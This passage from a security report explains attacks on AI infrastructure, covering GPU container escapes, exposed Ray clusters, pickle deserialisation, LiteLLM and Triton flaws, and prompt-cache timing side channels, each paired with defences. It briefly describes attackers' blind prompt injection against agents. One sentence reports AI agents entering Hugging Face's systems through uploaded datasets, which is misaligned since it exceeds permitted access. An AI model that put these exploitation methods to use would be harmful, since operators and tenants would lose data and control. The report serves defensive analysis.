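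Wiz made an image in which mounting the first item on the toolkit's list replaced the contents of the folder that held the other items. The next item, which had been an ordinary file when the toolkit made the list, became a link to the top of the host's file system. The toolkit followed the link and mounted all of the host's files in the container.

The container could only read these files, but that was enough to expose other customers' data. The host's container software receives commands through a socket, a channel that still accepts messages when the files around it are read-only. The researchers then used this socket to start another container with full rights over the host.

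The flaw scored 9.0. NVIDIA released a fix 25 days after Wiz reported it, but its security team later found the patch was incomplete. Wiz held back the technical details while NVIDIA prepared a second fix, in version 1.17.4 of the toolkit. The remaining flaw received its own number, CVE-2025-23359, and a score of 8.3, according to The Hacker News (2025).

A second flaw, CVE-2025-23266, was simpler to exploit. Wiz explains in *NVIDIAScape*, its nickname for the flaw, that one of the toolkit's hooks took its environment variables from the container image. These are settings that a program receives when it starts, and Linux has one that makes a program load an extra library. An attacker could set this variable in the image and include a malicious library there. The hook would then run the attacker's code on the host as root. Building such an image took three lines of instructions.

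NVIDIAScape also scored 9.0. The researchers reported it in May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, and NVIDIA fixed it in July with version 1.17.8. Operators who couldn't upgrade immediately could switch off the hook. Operators could also avoid the 2024 flaw by using the Container Device Interface, a newer way of adding GPUs to containers. But in toolkit versions before 1.17.5, NVIDIAScape affected only hosts that used that interface.

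Wiz estimated that the 2024 flaw affected more than 35% of cloud environments. Security Affairs' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw could allow access to the underlying host* puts the figure at 33%, based on an analysis of over 100,000 public cloud environments. For NVIDIAScape, Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025) reports 37% of all cloud services, while Red Hot Cyber reports 37% of cloud environments that use AI.

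These percentages estimate how widespread the vulnerable software was, not how many break-ins occurred. The danger to each operator depended largely on who could choose the images. A company that ran only its own images was at risk mainly if an attacker tampered with one or tricked an employee into running a malicious one. A provider that let customers run their own images was much more exposed. Wiz found that the 2024 flaw was exploitable at several cloud providers. In some cases, an attacker could have used it to take control of a whole Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines managed together) that several customers shared.

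Wiz, which sells products that find such "old-school" flaws, concludes that they are the immediate threat to AI systems and that futuristic AI-based attacks get too much attention. Its research shows that the flaws are serious and that real services were vulnerable, but not that attackers were using them.

### The NHN Cloud breach

Attackers broke into NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju. According to *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026), the centre opened in October 2023 and serves about 200 institutions and commercial clients. NHN Cloud added NVIDIA's B300 GPUs there in August 2026.

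Attackers exploited flaws in NVIDIA's GPU drivers to break into NHN Cloud containers at Gwangju, according to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud's Hypervisor* (2026), which summarises a report by the security news site BleepingComputer. NHN Cloud found malware on some of its hypervisors and signs that some customers' virtual machines on a compromised hypervisor had communicated with outside systems. The first known intrusion attempt came at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November 2026, and NHN Cloud published a notice on 6 December.

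NHN Cloud blocked the attackers' addresses, isolated the machines they had used and disabled the interface of a compromised management tool. It also revoked access rights that it believed had leaked. The company reported the breach to the Korea Internet & Security Agency and began notifying affected customers individually. It has more than 7,200 customers, including the Bank of Korea, across all its services, but has not said how many the breach affected.

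NHN Cloud has not confirmed any leak of personal data, which leaves open whether the attackers took other data, such as models or training sets. Faisal writes that NHN Cloud said the content of services on the affected customer servers had been exposed, but neither ThreatRoundup nor KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) reports this.

It is also unclear how the attackers got from a container to the hypervisors. On many Linux servers, the hypervisor is part of the host's kernel. If the containers ran directly on such a server, a single driver flaw could have given the attackers control of the kernel, including the hypervisor. If the containers ran inside virtual machines, the attackers would also have needed a flaw in the hypervisor, stolen credentials or something similar. The compromised management tool and the leaked access rights make stolen credentials plausible.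 If the attackers did use stolen credentials, the driver flaw gave them only their initial access, and much of the damage resulted from poor control of credentials.

NHN Cloud has not identified the driver flaws. ThreatRoundup lists five high-severity candidates from NVIDIA's bulletin of 30 September, but there were 63 such flaws in the driver alone, and nothing yet connects any of them to the breach. If the attackers used one of the 63, a patch had been available for 60 days before the first known attempt, and faster updates might have stopped them. A flaw that NVIDIA didn't know about would have had no patch. NHN Cloud says it has since applied security patches but, as KBY Technologies notes, it has not said which ones. NHN Cloud has not linked the breach to the Container Toolkit.

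NHN Cloud says attackers used flaws in GPU drivers against an AI data centre and reached the software that separates its customers. The public account of the breach comes from the company itself, and its investigation is not finished, but the case shows that these flaws are no longer a concern only for researchers.

### Why operators are slow to patch GPU hosts

Updating the driver on a GPU host usually means stopping everything that uses the GPU. Linux can't replace the driver's kernel module while programs are using it, and many operators restart the whole machine to make sure the new version loads. A web company can often move its traffic to other servers during an update, but a training run may occupy hundreds of GPUs for weeks, and all of them may have to stop if one machine drops out. Developers save the state of a run at intervals so that they can resume it, but they lose any work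 since the last save, and the GPUs sit idle during the update.

Software versions also depend on one another. Each release of NVIDIA's CUDA libraries needs a minimum driver version, and the frameworks used to train and run models are built for particular CUDA releases. An operator who changes the driver may have to retest the whole combination, because an update could make a model slower or stop it from running.

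NVIDIA issued driver bulletins in October 2025 and in January, May and September 2026, so an operator had to repeat the update every three or four months. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (GPU Display Driver) Product January 2026 Security Update Advisory* (2026) lists affected versions in the long-running 535 series, one of several driver series that NVIDIA maintains in parallel.

For example, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, describes 11 servers at a financial company, on a network with no outside connections. The servers had 55 GPUs and five different driver versions between them. Four servers had versions within the range that the GPUBreach researchers found vulnerable. The writer's team had no support contract with NVIDIA, and Dell, which made the servers, had told them to contact NVIDIA directly.

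The team asked whether they had to patch, since an attacker would need local access. Any update would require an offline transfer and formal approval, so they wanted to know the exact requirements before scheduling the work. They also asked whether driver version 575.57.08, on a server with H100 GPUs, was affected. OSG (2026), a research-computing network, warned its member sites about the May flaws and listed the affected Linux series as 595, 580 and 535. The 575 series may have been left out because it was safe, or because NVIDIA no longer maintained it.

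Isolation from the internet reduces the risk on such a network, because an outsider would first have to get in. A public cloud lacks this protection, and its operators may have very little time to patch. NVIDIA published its bulletin on NVIDIAScape on 15 July 2025, and Wiz published a working demonstration two days later. An operator who waited for the next monthly maintenance window could have spent weeks running software that anyone could attack by following published instructions.

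### Defences

Since researchers keep finding flaws in this software, Wiz advises designers to assume there is always another. It argues that containers are too weak to be the only barrier between customers, and recommends at least one strong barrier, such as virtualisation. The table compares how the main options fare against an attacker who can already run code on a GPU.

| Arrangement | Software that receives the tenant's GPU commands | What the attacker needs to reach other tenants |
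|---|---|---|
| Containers on a shared host | The host's driver | A flaw in the driver or toolkit |
| The same, with a MIG partition for each container | The host's driver | A flaw in the driver or toolkit |
| Sandboxed containers on a shared host | The sandbox, then the host's driver | A driver flaw the sandbox doesn't block, or a toolkit flaw |
| Virtual machines that share a card | A driver in the virtual machine, then the host's Virtual GPU Manager | A flaw in the manager or hypervisor |
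| A virtual machine with its own GPU | A driver in the virtual machine | A flaw in the hypervisor or the hardware isolation |
| A whole machine for one tenant | A driver on that machine | A way into the provider's network or management systems |

MIG's hardware partitions may help against Rowhammer, but they protect much less against a driver flaw. Containers on the same host share one driver even when each has its own GPU partition, and an attacker who gains root on the host can access them all.

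A sandbox adds a layer of software between the container and the host's kernel. Google's gVisor, a widely used example, handles most of a program's requests itself, so the program has much less direct contact with the kernel. gVisor still has to pass GPU commands to the host's driver, although it can block the ones it doesn't recognise. The toolkit is another weakness because it runs on the host, outside the sandbox. Wiz confirmed that the 2024 flaw could expose the host's files inside a gVisor container. Wiz's method for taking over the rest of the host didn't work unchanged on some Linux systems, so the sandbox made the attack harder without preventing it.

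Giving each tenant a whole machine means that tenants no longer share a driver or kernel. But it is expensive, since the provider can't sell the unused capacity to anyone else, and it doesn't protect the provider's own systems if the machine holds credentials for them. Wiz describes how an attacker who escapes from a container could use secrets stored on the host to attack a cloud service's control systems, and through them reach other customers. Providers therefore also need to limit what each host can access. KBY Technologies recommends restricting outgoing connections from GPU machines, which would make it harder for malware to communicate with its operators.

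A virtual machine with its own GPU is a reasonable compromise for many tenants. A driver flaw alone won't let an attacker escape the virtual machine, though the provider still has to patch the hypervisor, and the Virtual GPU Manager if it also offers shared cards.

Operators can make patching less disruptive by updating a few machines at a time and sending new jobs to the patched ones. They can also start with the hosts that run strangers' code, where a local flaw is most dangerous. KBY Technologies suggests that customers who rent GPUs ask the provider in writing how it isolates tenants from the driver and how quickly it installs patches.

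## The servers, gateways and schedulers that run models

An attacker must already be able to run code on a machine to exploit its GPU driver. Model-serving software can provide that access because it takes requests over a network. On a badly configured server, one request may be enough to start a program.

SGLang and vLLM are inference servers for language models. NVIDIA's Triton serves models built with many different frameworks, and Ollama is a simpler server that people often install on their own machines. LiteLLM is a gateway to many companies' models, and Ray is a scheduler that spreads large jobs over a cluster of machines. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that 90% of cloud environments run AI software that the customer hosts, and 63% host their own models.

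The same faults recur in these programs. Many do not require a login by default, some load data in formats that can run code, and gateways store the credentials for many other services in one place.

### Ray and the missing login

Ray runs programs that users submit, dividing the work among the machines in a cluster. For years it ran programs from anyone who could connect to its job-submission interface. The missing login is listed as a vulnerability, CVE-2023-48022, but Ray's developers dispute that classification. They say Ray belongs inside a strictly controlled network, where the operator has to provide the isolation, so they never issued a direct fix.

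Many operators put Ray on the open internet anyway. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had compromised thousands of Ray servers, in what it called the first known campaign against AI workloads. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, by different attackers, that was active in November 2025 and may have begun in September 2024.

The attackers sent many addresses a small job that told the receiving machine to contact their server. If a cluster made contact, they knew it would run their code. They then used Ray's scheduler to start their software on every node. This software used about 60% of the processing power to mine cryptocurrency, hid its GPU use from Ray's dashboard and shut down rival miners. The attackers also used captured clusters to search for more victims.

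Besides computing power, the attackers stole the password to a company's production database and gained access through one server to 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz found that attackers could have copied models from such machines, but did not show that they did. One captured cluster had more than a thousand nodes and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. A second security company has since reported similar activity. In *AI Infrastructure Under Siege*, Toyama (2026) found that established botnets (networks of hijacked computers) were exploiting the same flaw.

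Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and only a portion of the rest were confirmed as vulnerable or compromised.

Ray 2.52.0, released in November 2025, introduced a login based on a secret token but left it off by default. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* rated that default 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The CVE Program then withdrew the identifier assigned to it. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model, and the entry conflicted with the 2023 one. An operator who relied on the catalogue would find the 2023 entry, which is disputed and lists no fixed version, and the withdrawn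 2025 entry.

Keeping Ray off the internet did not always protect it either. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains how a web page could reach a copy of Ray running on a developer's laptop. Ray rejected requests labelled as coming from a browser, but scripts in Firefox and Safari can change that label. Attackers could combine this with a trick that makes the browser treat their website and the local copy of Ray as the same site. They could then run commands on the laptop of a developer who had only visited a malicious page or been shown a malicious advertisement.

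Version 2.52.0 fixed this flaw. In August 2026 the US agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and gave federal agencies three days to deal with it. At the time, Saglam, writing for Ray's developer, Anyscale, said that the login was still optional and that the company was working to make it the default. According to Ray's documentation as of November 2026, the login is on by default for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from version 2.61. Older installations can be accessed without a login until their operators upgrade or switch it on.

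### Messages that can run code

A large model usually runs as several processes, often on different machines, that constantly exchange messages. Many inference servers are written in Python, which has a convenient format called pickle for turning almost any piece of data into a message and back. Turning the message back into data is called deserialisation. A pickle can contain instructions for rebuilding the data, and Python carries them out as it loads the message. Anyone who can send a pickle to a program that loads it can therefore run code on the program's machine.

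Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces how this mistake spread. In 2024 its researchers noticed that Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its models, received messages through ZeroMQ, a widely used messaging library. One of the library's functions loads each message it receives as a pickle. Llama Stack used this function on a network connection without checking who sent the messages.

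The researchers then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied it from one project to another, sometimes line for line. The vulnerable file in SGLang opens with "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server includes code from both.

| Software | Response |
|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data (October 2024) |
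| vLLM | Made a newer, safe engine the default (May 2025) |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that each message comes from a holder of a secret key (May 2025) |
| Modular Max Server | Replaced pickle with another data-only format (June 2025) |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes when Oligo published |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve, a research project | No fix when Oligo published |

The flaw spread as projects copied the code, and each project had to fix its own copy. Oligo says such flaws can persist without a CVE number, so scanners that look for known numbers could miss the unrepaired copies. Oligo lists major cloud companies and xAI among SGLang's adopters, but a company can use SGLang without exposing the vulnerable connection.

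Oligo demonstrated the attack on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server. It also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some clearly belonging to working inference servers. ZeroMQ has many uses outside AI, so the total is weak evidence of how many models were at risk. Oligo did not describe any criminal use of the flaw.

### Uploaded models as a way in

Model files can pose the same danger as messages, because developers often store weights in Python's pickle format. A company can avoid files from strangers, but a hosting platform has to load whatever its customers upload.

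Researchers at Wiz spent about a year testing three such platforms: Hugging Face, where developers share models and datasets; Replicate, which runs models for customers; and SAP AI Core, a service from the German software company SAP. According to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024), the researchers uploaded malicious models that ran their code inside the platform, escaped the containers meant to confine that code, and moved through the service to other customers' data.

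The researchers reached confidential material on all three platforms. They put the total at millions of items, including models, datasets and code. The providers worked with them to fix the weaknesses. Such an attack doesn't depend on a model's answers, so a platform that tested only how an uploaded model responds to prompts would miss it.

The researchers meant no harm, but others have since broken in through customer uploads. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents entered Hugging Face's systems by uploading datasets whose description files made the site's software run the agents' code.

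### How an error message exposed Triton

Triton's weakness came from a feature meant to make it faster. Triton passes each request to a backend, the component that handles models from a particular framework. In the Python backend, one process receives the request and another runs the model. They exchange data through shared memory, which both can read and write. This memory has a long, unique name, and its privacy depended on outsiders not knowing it.

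Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how an attacker could learn the name of the Python backend's internal shared memory region. A specially made, very large request caused an error in the backend, and the error message sent back to the user included the region's full name.

Triton also lets its users pass data through shared memory, which saves sending large inputs over the network. A user registers an area by name, and Triton reads the model's input from it or writes the output to it. But Triton didn't check whether the named area belonged to the user. An attacker with the leaked name could register the backend's private area and read or alter its contents through ordinary requests.

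That area also held the backend's internal messages and control data. Wiz concluded that an attacker could corrupt this data, or forge messages, to take over the whole server without logging in. The attacker could then steal models, read users' data or change the answers they received. Wiz withheld the details of the takeover step, so its public account gives less evidence for the takeover than for the leak and the memory access.

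Wiz reported the flaws on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released a patch on 4 August. Someone reviewing either part of the program alone could easily have thought it harmless, because a leaked name does little harm by itself and a fast way to share memory is useful.

### LiteLLM and the keys it holds

A LiteLLM gateway can hold a company's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft's Azure and Google's Gemini. It may also have permissions in the company's cloud account and connections to its internal systems. An attacker who takes over the gateway can use all of these.

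The flaw that attackers exploited in 2026, CVE-2026-42271, was in LiteLLM's feature for connecting tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) use outside tools such as databases and code repositories. An MCP server is the program that offers those tools. LiteLLM let users test a connection to an MCP server before saving its settings. If the server was to run on the same machine as LiteLLM, the settings included the command to start it, and LiteLLM ran whatever command it received.

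According to the catalogue record republished by GCVE (2026), an attacker could run a command with any valid LiteLLM key, even one issued to a user with few rights. The command ran with the gateway's rights. In LiteLLM's official container images, that meant root, at least inside the container, according to runZero's *Latest LiteLLM vulnerabilities*.

LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaffer, stressed in *Security Update* (2026) that nobody could exploit the flaw without a key. They discuss it under a related number, CVE-2026-30623, which could confuse an operator searching for the other number. Their fix, in version 1.83.7, limits the test feature to administrators and allows only a short list of programs. The list includes Python and Docker, which can run almost any code, so the restriction to administrators probably provides most of the protection.

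Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* reports that researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai could bypass the requirement for a key by using a separate flaw in Starlette, the web framework that LiteLLM uses to handle requests. On a server with both flaws, a stranger could run commands without a key.

On 8 June 2026, CISA listed CVE-2026-42271 as exploited and gave federal agencies two weeks to act. It published no details of the attacks, and its entry lists use by ransomware groups as "Unknown". But Wiz cites outside researchers who linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that combined the two flaws. There is also independent evidence that attackers remained interested. According to GCVE, honeypots run by the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks attacks on the internet, received 167 connections associated with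 the flaw on 7 November. Those attempts on decoys do not show how many real gateways attackers captured.

In March 2026, a criminal group published malicious versions of the LiteLLM gateway in the main public library of Python software. In late April, attackers began to exploit CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in LiteLLM's code for checking users' keys, within days of its disclosure. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) describes the flaw as an SQL injection that opened the gateway's database to attackers.

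Upgrading fixes these vulnerabilities, but keys that an attacker has already copied still work until the operator replaces them. Help Net Security therefore relays advice to change every credential stored in the gateway.

### What attackers did with Wiz's decoys

Wiz ran honeypots for LiteLLM, Ollama, ChromaDB (a database for AI applications) and several tools for building agents, including LangChain, Flowise and Langflow, to see what attackers do with such software. In August 2026, it published the results of 90 days of observation.

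Some attackers used CVE-2026-42271 to install a cryptocurrency miner. Their program also sent the reply that LiteLLM expected from a genuine MCP server, so the connection test appeared to succeed. It then deleted its files while the miner kept running in memory, which left investigators little to find on the disk. Others exploited CVE-2026-59822, a flaw that Wiz had discovered. When LiteLLM's check of an MCP user's token failed, LiteLLM treated the sender as an unrestricted user, so a one-character token was enough.

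Another group of attacks went through the agents. The attackers sent prompts intended to make an agent run a command on its machine. They could not see the result, so the command made the machine contact an address they controlled, from which they could tell it had worked. Wiz calls this blind prompt injection. In successful cases, the attackers then installed a miner. Wiz saw the commands that ran but did not capture the wording of the prompts, and its example prompt is a reconstruction.

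Once inside, some attackers showed detailed knowledge of AI software. They read LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory because it was not stored in a file. On gateways that still had the default master key, they asked the model for its name. Wiz thinks the answer helped them decide whether to steal the key, run models at the owner's expense or move on. One attacker hid a miner in a folder with the same name as the settings folder for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

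The attackers mostly wanted computing power, keys and access to models. The study is good evidence that they have adapted their tools to this software, but it doesn't count attacks or attackers. It also doesn't compare its results with those from decoys for ordinary web software or from an earlier period, so it cannot show that attackers are moving towards AI systems. Decoys on the open internet mainly attract people who scan widely for easy targets, so a patient intruder who wanted one laboratory's weights would probably not appear in the data. Wiz describes no decoys for GPU drivers or firmware, so the study provides no evidence about attacks at those levels.

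### Monitoring tools and management computers

Operators also run software to monitor the hardware. NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter reads each GPU's temperature, memory use, workload and errors, and publishes them at a web address for other programs to collect. Markovic (2026), in *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*, reports that researchers at the company Lava searched for such addresses between March and May 2026 and found more than 2,000 servers publishing this information on the open internet without requiring a login. The data covered over 12,000 GPUs, worth an estimated $100 million, at nearly 300 organisations.

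The readings would help an attacker choose a target, because they show which machines have the most valuable GPUs, how busy they are and whether they are faulty. The readings don't contain prompts or weights.

About a quarter of the servers also exposed pages meant for debugging the exporter. Some of these pages keep each request open for as long as the sender specifies, which takes up memory, so enough requests at once could crash the exporter. This flaw is now numbered CVE-2026-47483. The researchers at first blamed careless operators, but then reproduced the problem with NVIDIA's official container, unmodified. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 8.2 and says it might also disclose information. If the exporter crashed, operators who watch the GPU's error counters for signs of Rowhammer could lose that warning during an attack.

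AMD's own exporter had a more direct flaw, which let a remote attacker without a login change the GPU's settings, though only where operators had installed one particular package. AMD argues that firewalls in modern data centres greatly reduce the practical risk. Lava's search gives some reason to doubt this, since operators had left thousands of machines with NVIDIA's equivalent exporter open to the internet.

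Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the main circuit board with its own network connection. It works even when the server is switched off, and lets an administrator restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely. An intruder who controls the BMC can therefore bypass the operating system and all its protections. A cloud provider has to keep these controllers on a network that its customers cannot reach.

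Some providers do not fully separate their tenants. Nanos and colleagues, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, tested 32 clusters from 25 specialised GPU clouds between April and July 2026. They could see information about other tenants through open BMC networks and through monitoring dashboards that mistakenly gave customers an administrator's view. On some services answering public requests to models, poorly configured Kubernetes networks let them read other tenants' data. They do not say how many of the 25 providers had each fault. They notified the providers and either checked the repairs themselves or received written confirmation.

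### Ordinary faults with more behind them

Most of these weaknesses, including missing logins, default passwords and SQL injection, would have been familiar to a web developer twenty years ago. Programmers have also long known not to load pickle files from untrusted sources, and a firewall would have stopped much of the Ray campaign. The case for treating AI servers as a separate security problem therefore looks weak. Yang and colleagues partly agree, calling the risks "often mundane in mechanism but severe in consequence".

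Breaking into this software has different consequences from breaking into an ordinary web server because of what it controls. An intruder on a web server may find a database and a modest processor. A Ray cluster can provide thousands of machines, and an A100 GPU costs $3 to $4 an hour to rent. A gateway holds keys that its owner's suppliers accept, and an inference server has both the model's weights and users' prompts in memory. The intruders seen so far have mostly mined cryptocurrency, though such access has other uses.

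The software is also new, and Yang and colleagues point out that established security databases often have no entries for it, so a scanner may not recognise an AI server. Scanners also usually check whether a program's version falls within a vulnerable range, but the inference server llama.cpp uses build numbers such as b7824, and other projects release development snapshots. A scanner built for conventional version numbers can report a safe program as vulnerable or miss a vulnerable one.

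Open development gives operators less time to patch. Wiz found that attackers often start work on an attack when a fix appears in a project's public code, before the flaw has a CVE number, so operators who wait for that number may patch too late.

The remedies are mostly ordinary too: requiring a login, keeping the servers off the internet, giving each gateway only the rights it needs and installing updates quickly. Wiz also recommends watching for unexpected behaviour, such as an inference server opening a command line. This is harder with Ray, where running new programs is normal. Lumelsky and Elbaz warn that tools for scanning code or settings won't detect these attacks, because the attackers use Ray as its developers intended.

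## Data that leaks through shared hardware and traffic

An intruder who takes over an inference server can read its users' prompts, but prompts can also leak without a break-in, through side channels. A side channel reveals information through timing, size, power use or leftover data instead of through an intended output. By measuring these effects, an observer can learn something about another person's data without getting past any control, even when every component works as designed.

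### Data left in GPU memory

Besides its main memory, a GPU has a small area of fast memory, called local memory, for each group of processing cores. Programs use it to store numbers they need repeatedly. A GPU usually runs one short program to the end before it starts the next, which may belong to another user. If nothing clears local memory in between, the next program can read what the last one left.

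In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), the security company Trail of Bits tested for this with two programs. One repeatedly filled local memory with a known number, while the other looked for that number in memory it had never written to. The researchers tested 11 devices from seven vendors and found the leak on GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. Google later found it on some GPUs from Imagination. Arm and NVIDIA, which makes most of the GPUs in AI data centres, confirmed that theirs were unaffected.

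The researchers then eavesdropped on a chat with a 7-billion-parameter model running on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT. This card has 84 groups of cores with 64 kilobytes of local memory each, so an attacker could collect about 5.5 megabytes each time the GPU ran a program, which added up to 181 megabytes per query. This was a small part of the data passing through the GPU, but it included about 80 megabytes of weights, enough to identify which public model the victim was using. The attacker could then download a copy.

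Because the attacker had the model's weights, they needed only the input to its final layer. This input is a list of numbers that takes up about 4 kilobytes and fits entirely in local memory. The final layer combines the list with its weights to produce the next token, so the attacker could repeat the calculation and read the victim's answer token by token.

The stolen text contained repeated, missing and wrong words, but Trail of Bits, which published no error rate, judged it more than sufficient to reveal the answer. The researchers made the attack easier by replacing part of the victim's software, llama.cpp, with a faster routine that kept the whole list in local memory. They believed the attack would work against the original version with a more complex calculation.

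The fix is to clear local memory after each program, before another can run. One open-source driver for AMD cards already cleared it with a separate GPU program, but an attacker's program could run first. By January 2024, Apple had fixed its newest chips but not the M2 MacBook Air, Qualcomm had patched some devices, and AMD was still working on a fix. According to CERT/CC, which coordinated the disclosure, the researchers thought many machine-learning programs might be affected, including some in data centres. Trail of Bits considered the large cloud providers less exposed because they rarely let unrelated customers share a GPU, though it couldn't confirm this.

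### Timing a shared prompt cache

An attacker who uses the same AI service as the victim doesn't need to run code on the service's GPUs. Many inference servers keep the KV cache of a finished request and reuse it for later requests that start with the same text. The match has to begin at the first token because each token's stored results depend on all the tokens before it. The server skips the computation for the matching part and starts answering sooner.

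Suppose a server takes 100 milliseconds to handle any request, plus 0.2 milliseconds for each token it has to read, and network delays typically vary by 20 milliseconds. An attacker has a copy of a confidential 2,000-token contract and wants to know whether another customer has asked the service about it. The attacker sends the contract followed by a short question.

- If nobody has sent the contract recently, the answer starts after about 100 + 2,000 × 0.2 = 500 milliseconds.
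- If someone has, the server reads only the question, and the answer starts after about 100 milliseconds.

A fast answer therefore suggests that someone else's request began with the same text. To check that the server isn't unusually fast, the attacker can change the contract's first word. The text then matches nothing in the cache, so the answer should take 500 milliseconds.

Recovering unknown text is much harder. If the attacker knows the first 2,000 tokens and guesses the next one, a correct guess saves only another 0.2 milliseconds. Averaging *n* measurements reduces the noise from 20 milliseconds to 20/√*n* milliseconds, so it takes (20/0.2)² = 10,000 measurements just to make the noise as small as the signal. Each attempt also puts the attacker's guess in the cache, so the server answers a repeat of that guess quickly whether or not it was right.

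Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, looked for shared caches at 17 providers in September and October 2024. They sent prompts of 5,000 random letters from one account, then sent prompts with the same first 95% from another, and compared the response times with those for new random prompts. They detected caching at eight providers. Seven of these, including OpenAI for one of its models, shared a cache among all their customers. Gu and colleagues could not extract other people's prompts, because they couldn't reliably detect whether one more token was cached. But they expected it to be easier to guess private details in a prompt that followed a known template.

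Later experiments support that expectation. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) ran three published attacks against servers with a shared cache. One attack, which had to find the first token of a private detail among 467 candidates, succeeded 92.4% of the time with a 14-billion-parameter model. It succeeded only 6.2% of the time with a 1.8-billion-parameter model, which processes prompts too quickly to leave a clear timing difference. Another attack, which had to find a patient's name and medical condition among 250,000 combinations, succeeded 59.4% of the time with the larger model. The conditions favored the attacker, who knew the text before the secret and could clear the cache between attempts.

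Longer shared text also produces a larger timing difference. In measurements from Addagada's *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), an answer started in 37% of the uncached time with 1,447 cached tokens, and in 22% with 2,119. Coding assistants are a particular concern because the long shared text may be a company's confidential source code.

Some services cache whole answers and reuse them for questions with similar meanings. Yan and Zhang tested such a cache with 40 medical topics. An attacker identified the topic of someone else's question from timing alone in 54 to 62% of trials, compared with 2.5% by chance.

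### Separate caches and the gateway problem

A provider can prevent these attacks by giving each customer a separate cache. At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues contacted them, and commercial services now commonly limit a cache to one organisation, workspace or account. Coworkers who share a cache can still probe one another's prompts, which matters if some handle secrets others shouldn't see.

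It also assumes that the provider knows who its customers are. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts that called them directly. He then sent the same kind of requests through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. By default OpenRouter uses its own credentials, so a provider treats all OpenRouter users as one organisation and lets them share a cache.

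Through OpenRouter, Fahey found that users shared a cache at all three providers, Fireworks, Groq and OpenAI. At Fireworks, timing revealed the sharing. At Groq, the attacker didn't need to measure timing, because replies included the number of tokens that came from the cache, and every reply that gave a number showed a match. At OpenAI, 4.8% of the attacker's requests showed a match. The sharing disappeared when users supplied their own provider keys. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but Fahey heard nothing further.

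Separate caches use more computing time, because the server has to process the same public text again for each customer. In Yan and Zhang's tests on the 14-billion-parameter model, separate caches increased the wait before a typical answer started by 44 to 46%. Mirage, their alternative, keeps one cache and monitors for guessing. It gives each user a score for each sensitive opening text. The score rises by 1 whenever the user tries a new continuation and decays by 0.5% per second. Once the score exceeds 1, Mirage delays the answers so that they look like cache misses.

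Under Mirage, a normal user waits about 150 milliseconds, while someone making rapid guesses waits 418. Two quick guesses raise a user's score to 2. The score falls by 0.5% a second, so it takes about 138 seconds to return to 1, and by then the victim's text may have left the cache. Mirage reduced the success of all three attacks to 0.4% or less. But it scores each logged-in user separately, so an attacker with many accounts would seem to get one undelayed guess from each.

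### Competition for the GPU and its links

Programs that share hardware also compete for it. If two tenants' programs use the same path to memory, each slows the other down, so a program can detect when its neighbour is busy by timing its own reads. The same can happen on the links between GPUs, which carry results between the parts of a large model after each layer. These delays reveal the timing of a neighbour's work, and perhaps the kind of model it runs, but they don't directly reveal the text it processes. MIG's separate memory paths should remove much of the competition within a card.

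*Where the Savings Go* (2026) describes an attack that uses competition between requests on an inference server to detect a cached prompt without timing the answer to that prompt. While requests are waiting, a typical scheduler fills each step up to its token limit. If one request needs less work because its text is in the cache, the requests behind it are processed sooner.

Suppose the limit is 8,000 tokens per step. The attacker sends a group of short "listener" requests totalling 3,500 tokens, then a 6,000-token guess at the victim's text, then another 3,500 tokens of listeners. If the guess isn't in the cache, the first step handles the first group and 4,500 tokens of the guess, and the second group waits for the next step. If the guess is in the cache, both groups fit into one step. The attacker can therefore tell whether the guess was cached by checking whether the listeners finish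 in one step or two.

Delaying the answer to the guess doesn't help, because the listeners contain none of the victim's text and get their answers at the usual time. This is a serious problem for defences like Mirage, which Yan and Zhang tested against earlier attacks. Separate caches still work, because the attacker's guess then can't reuse another customer's cached text.

### The size and timing of encrypted traffic

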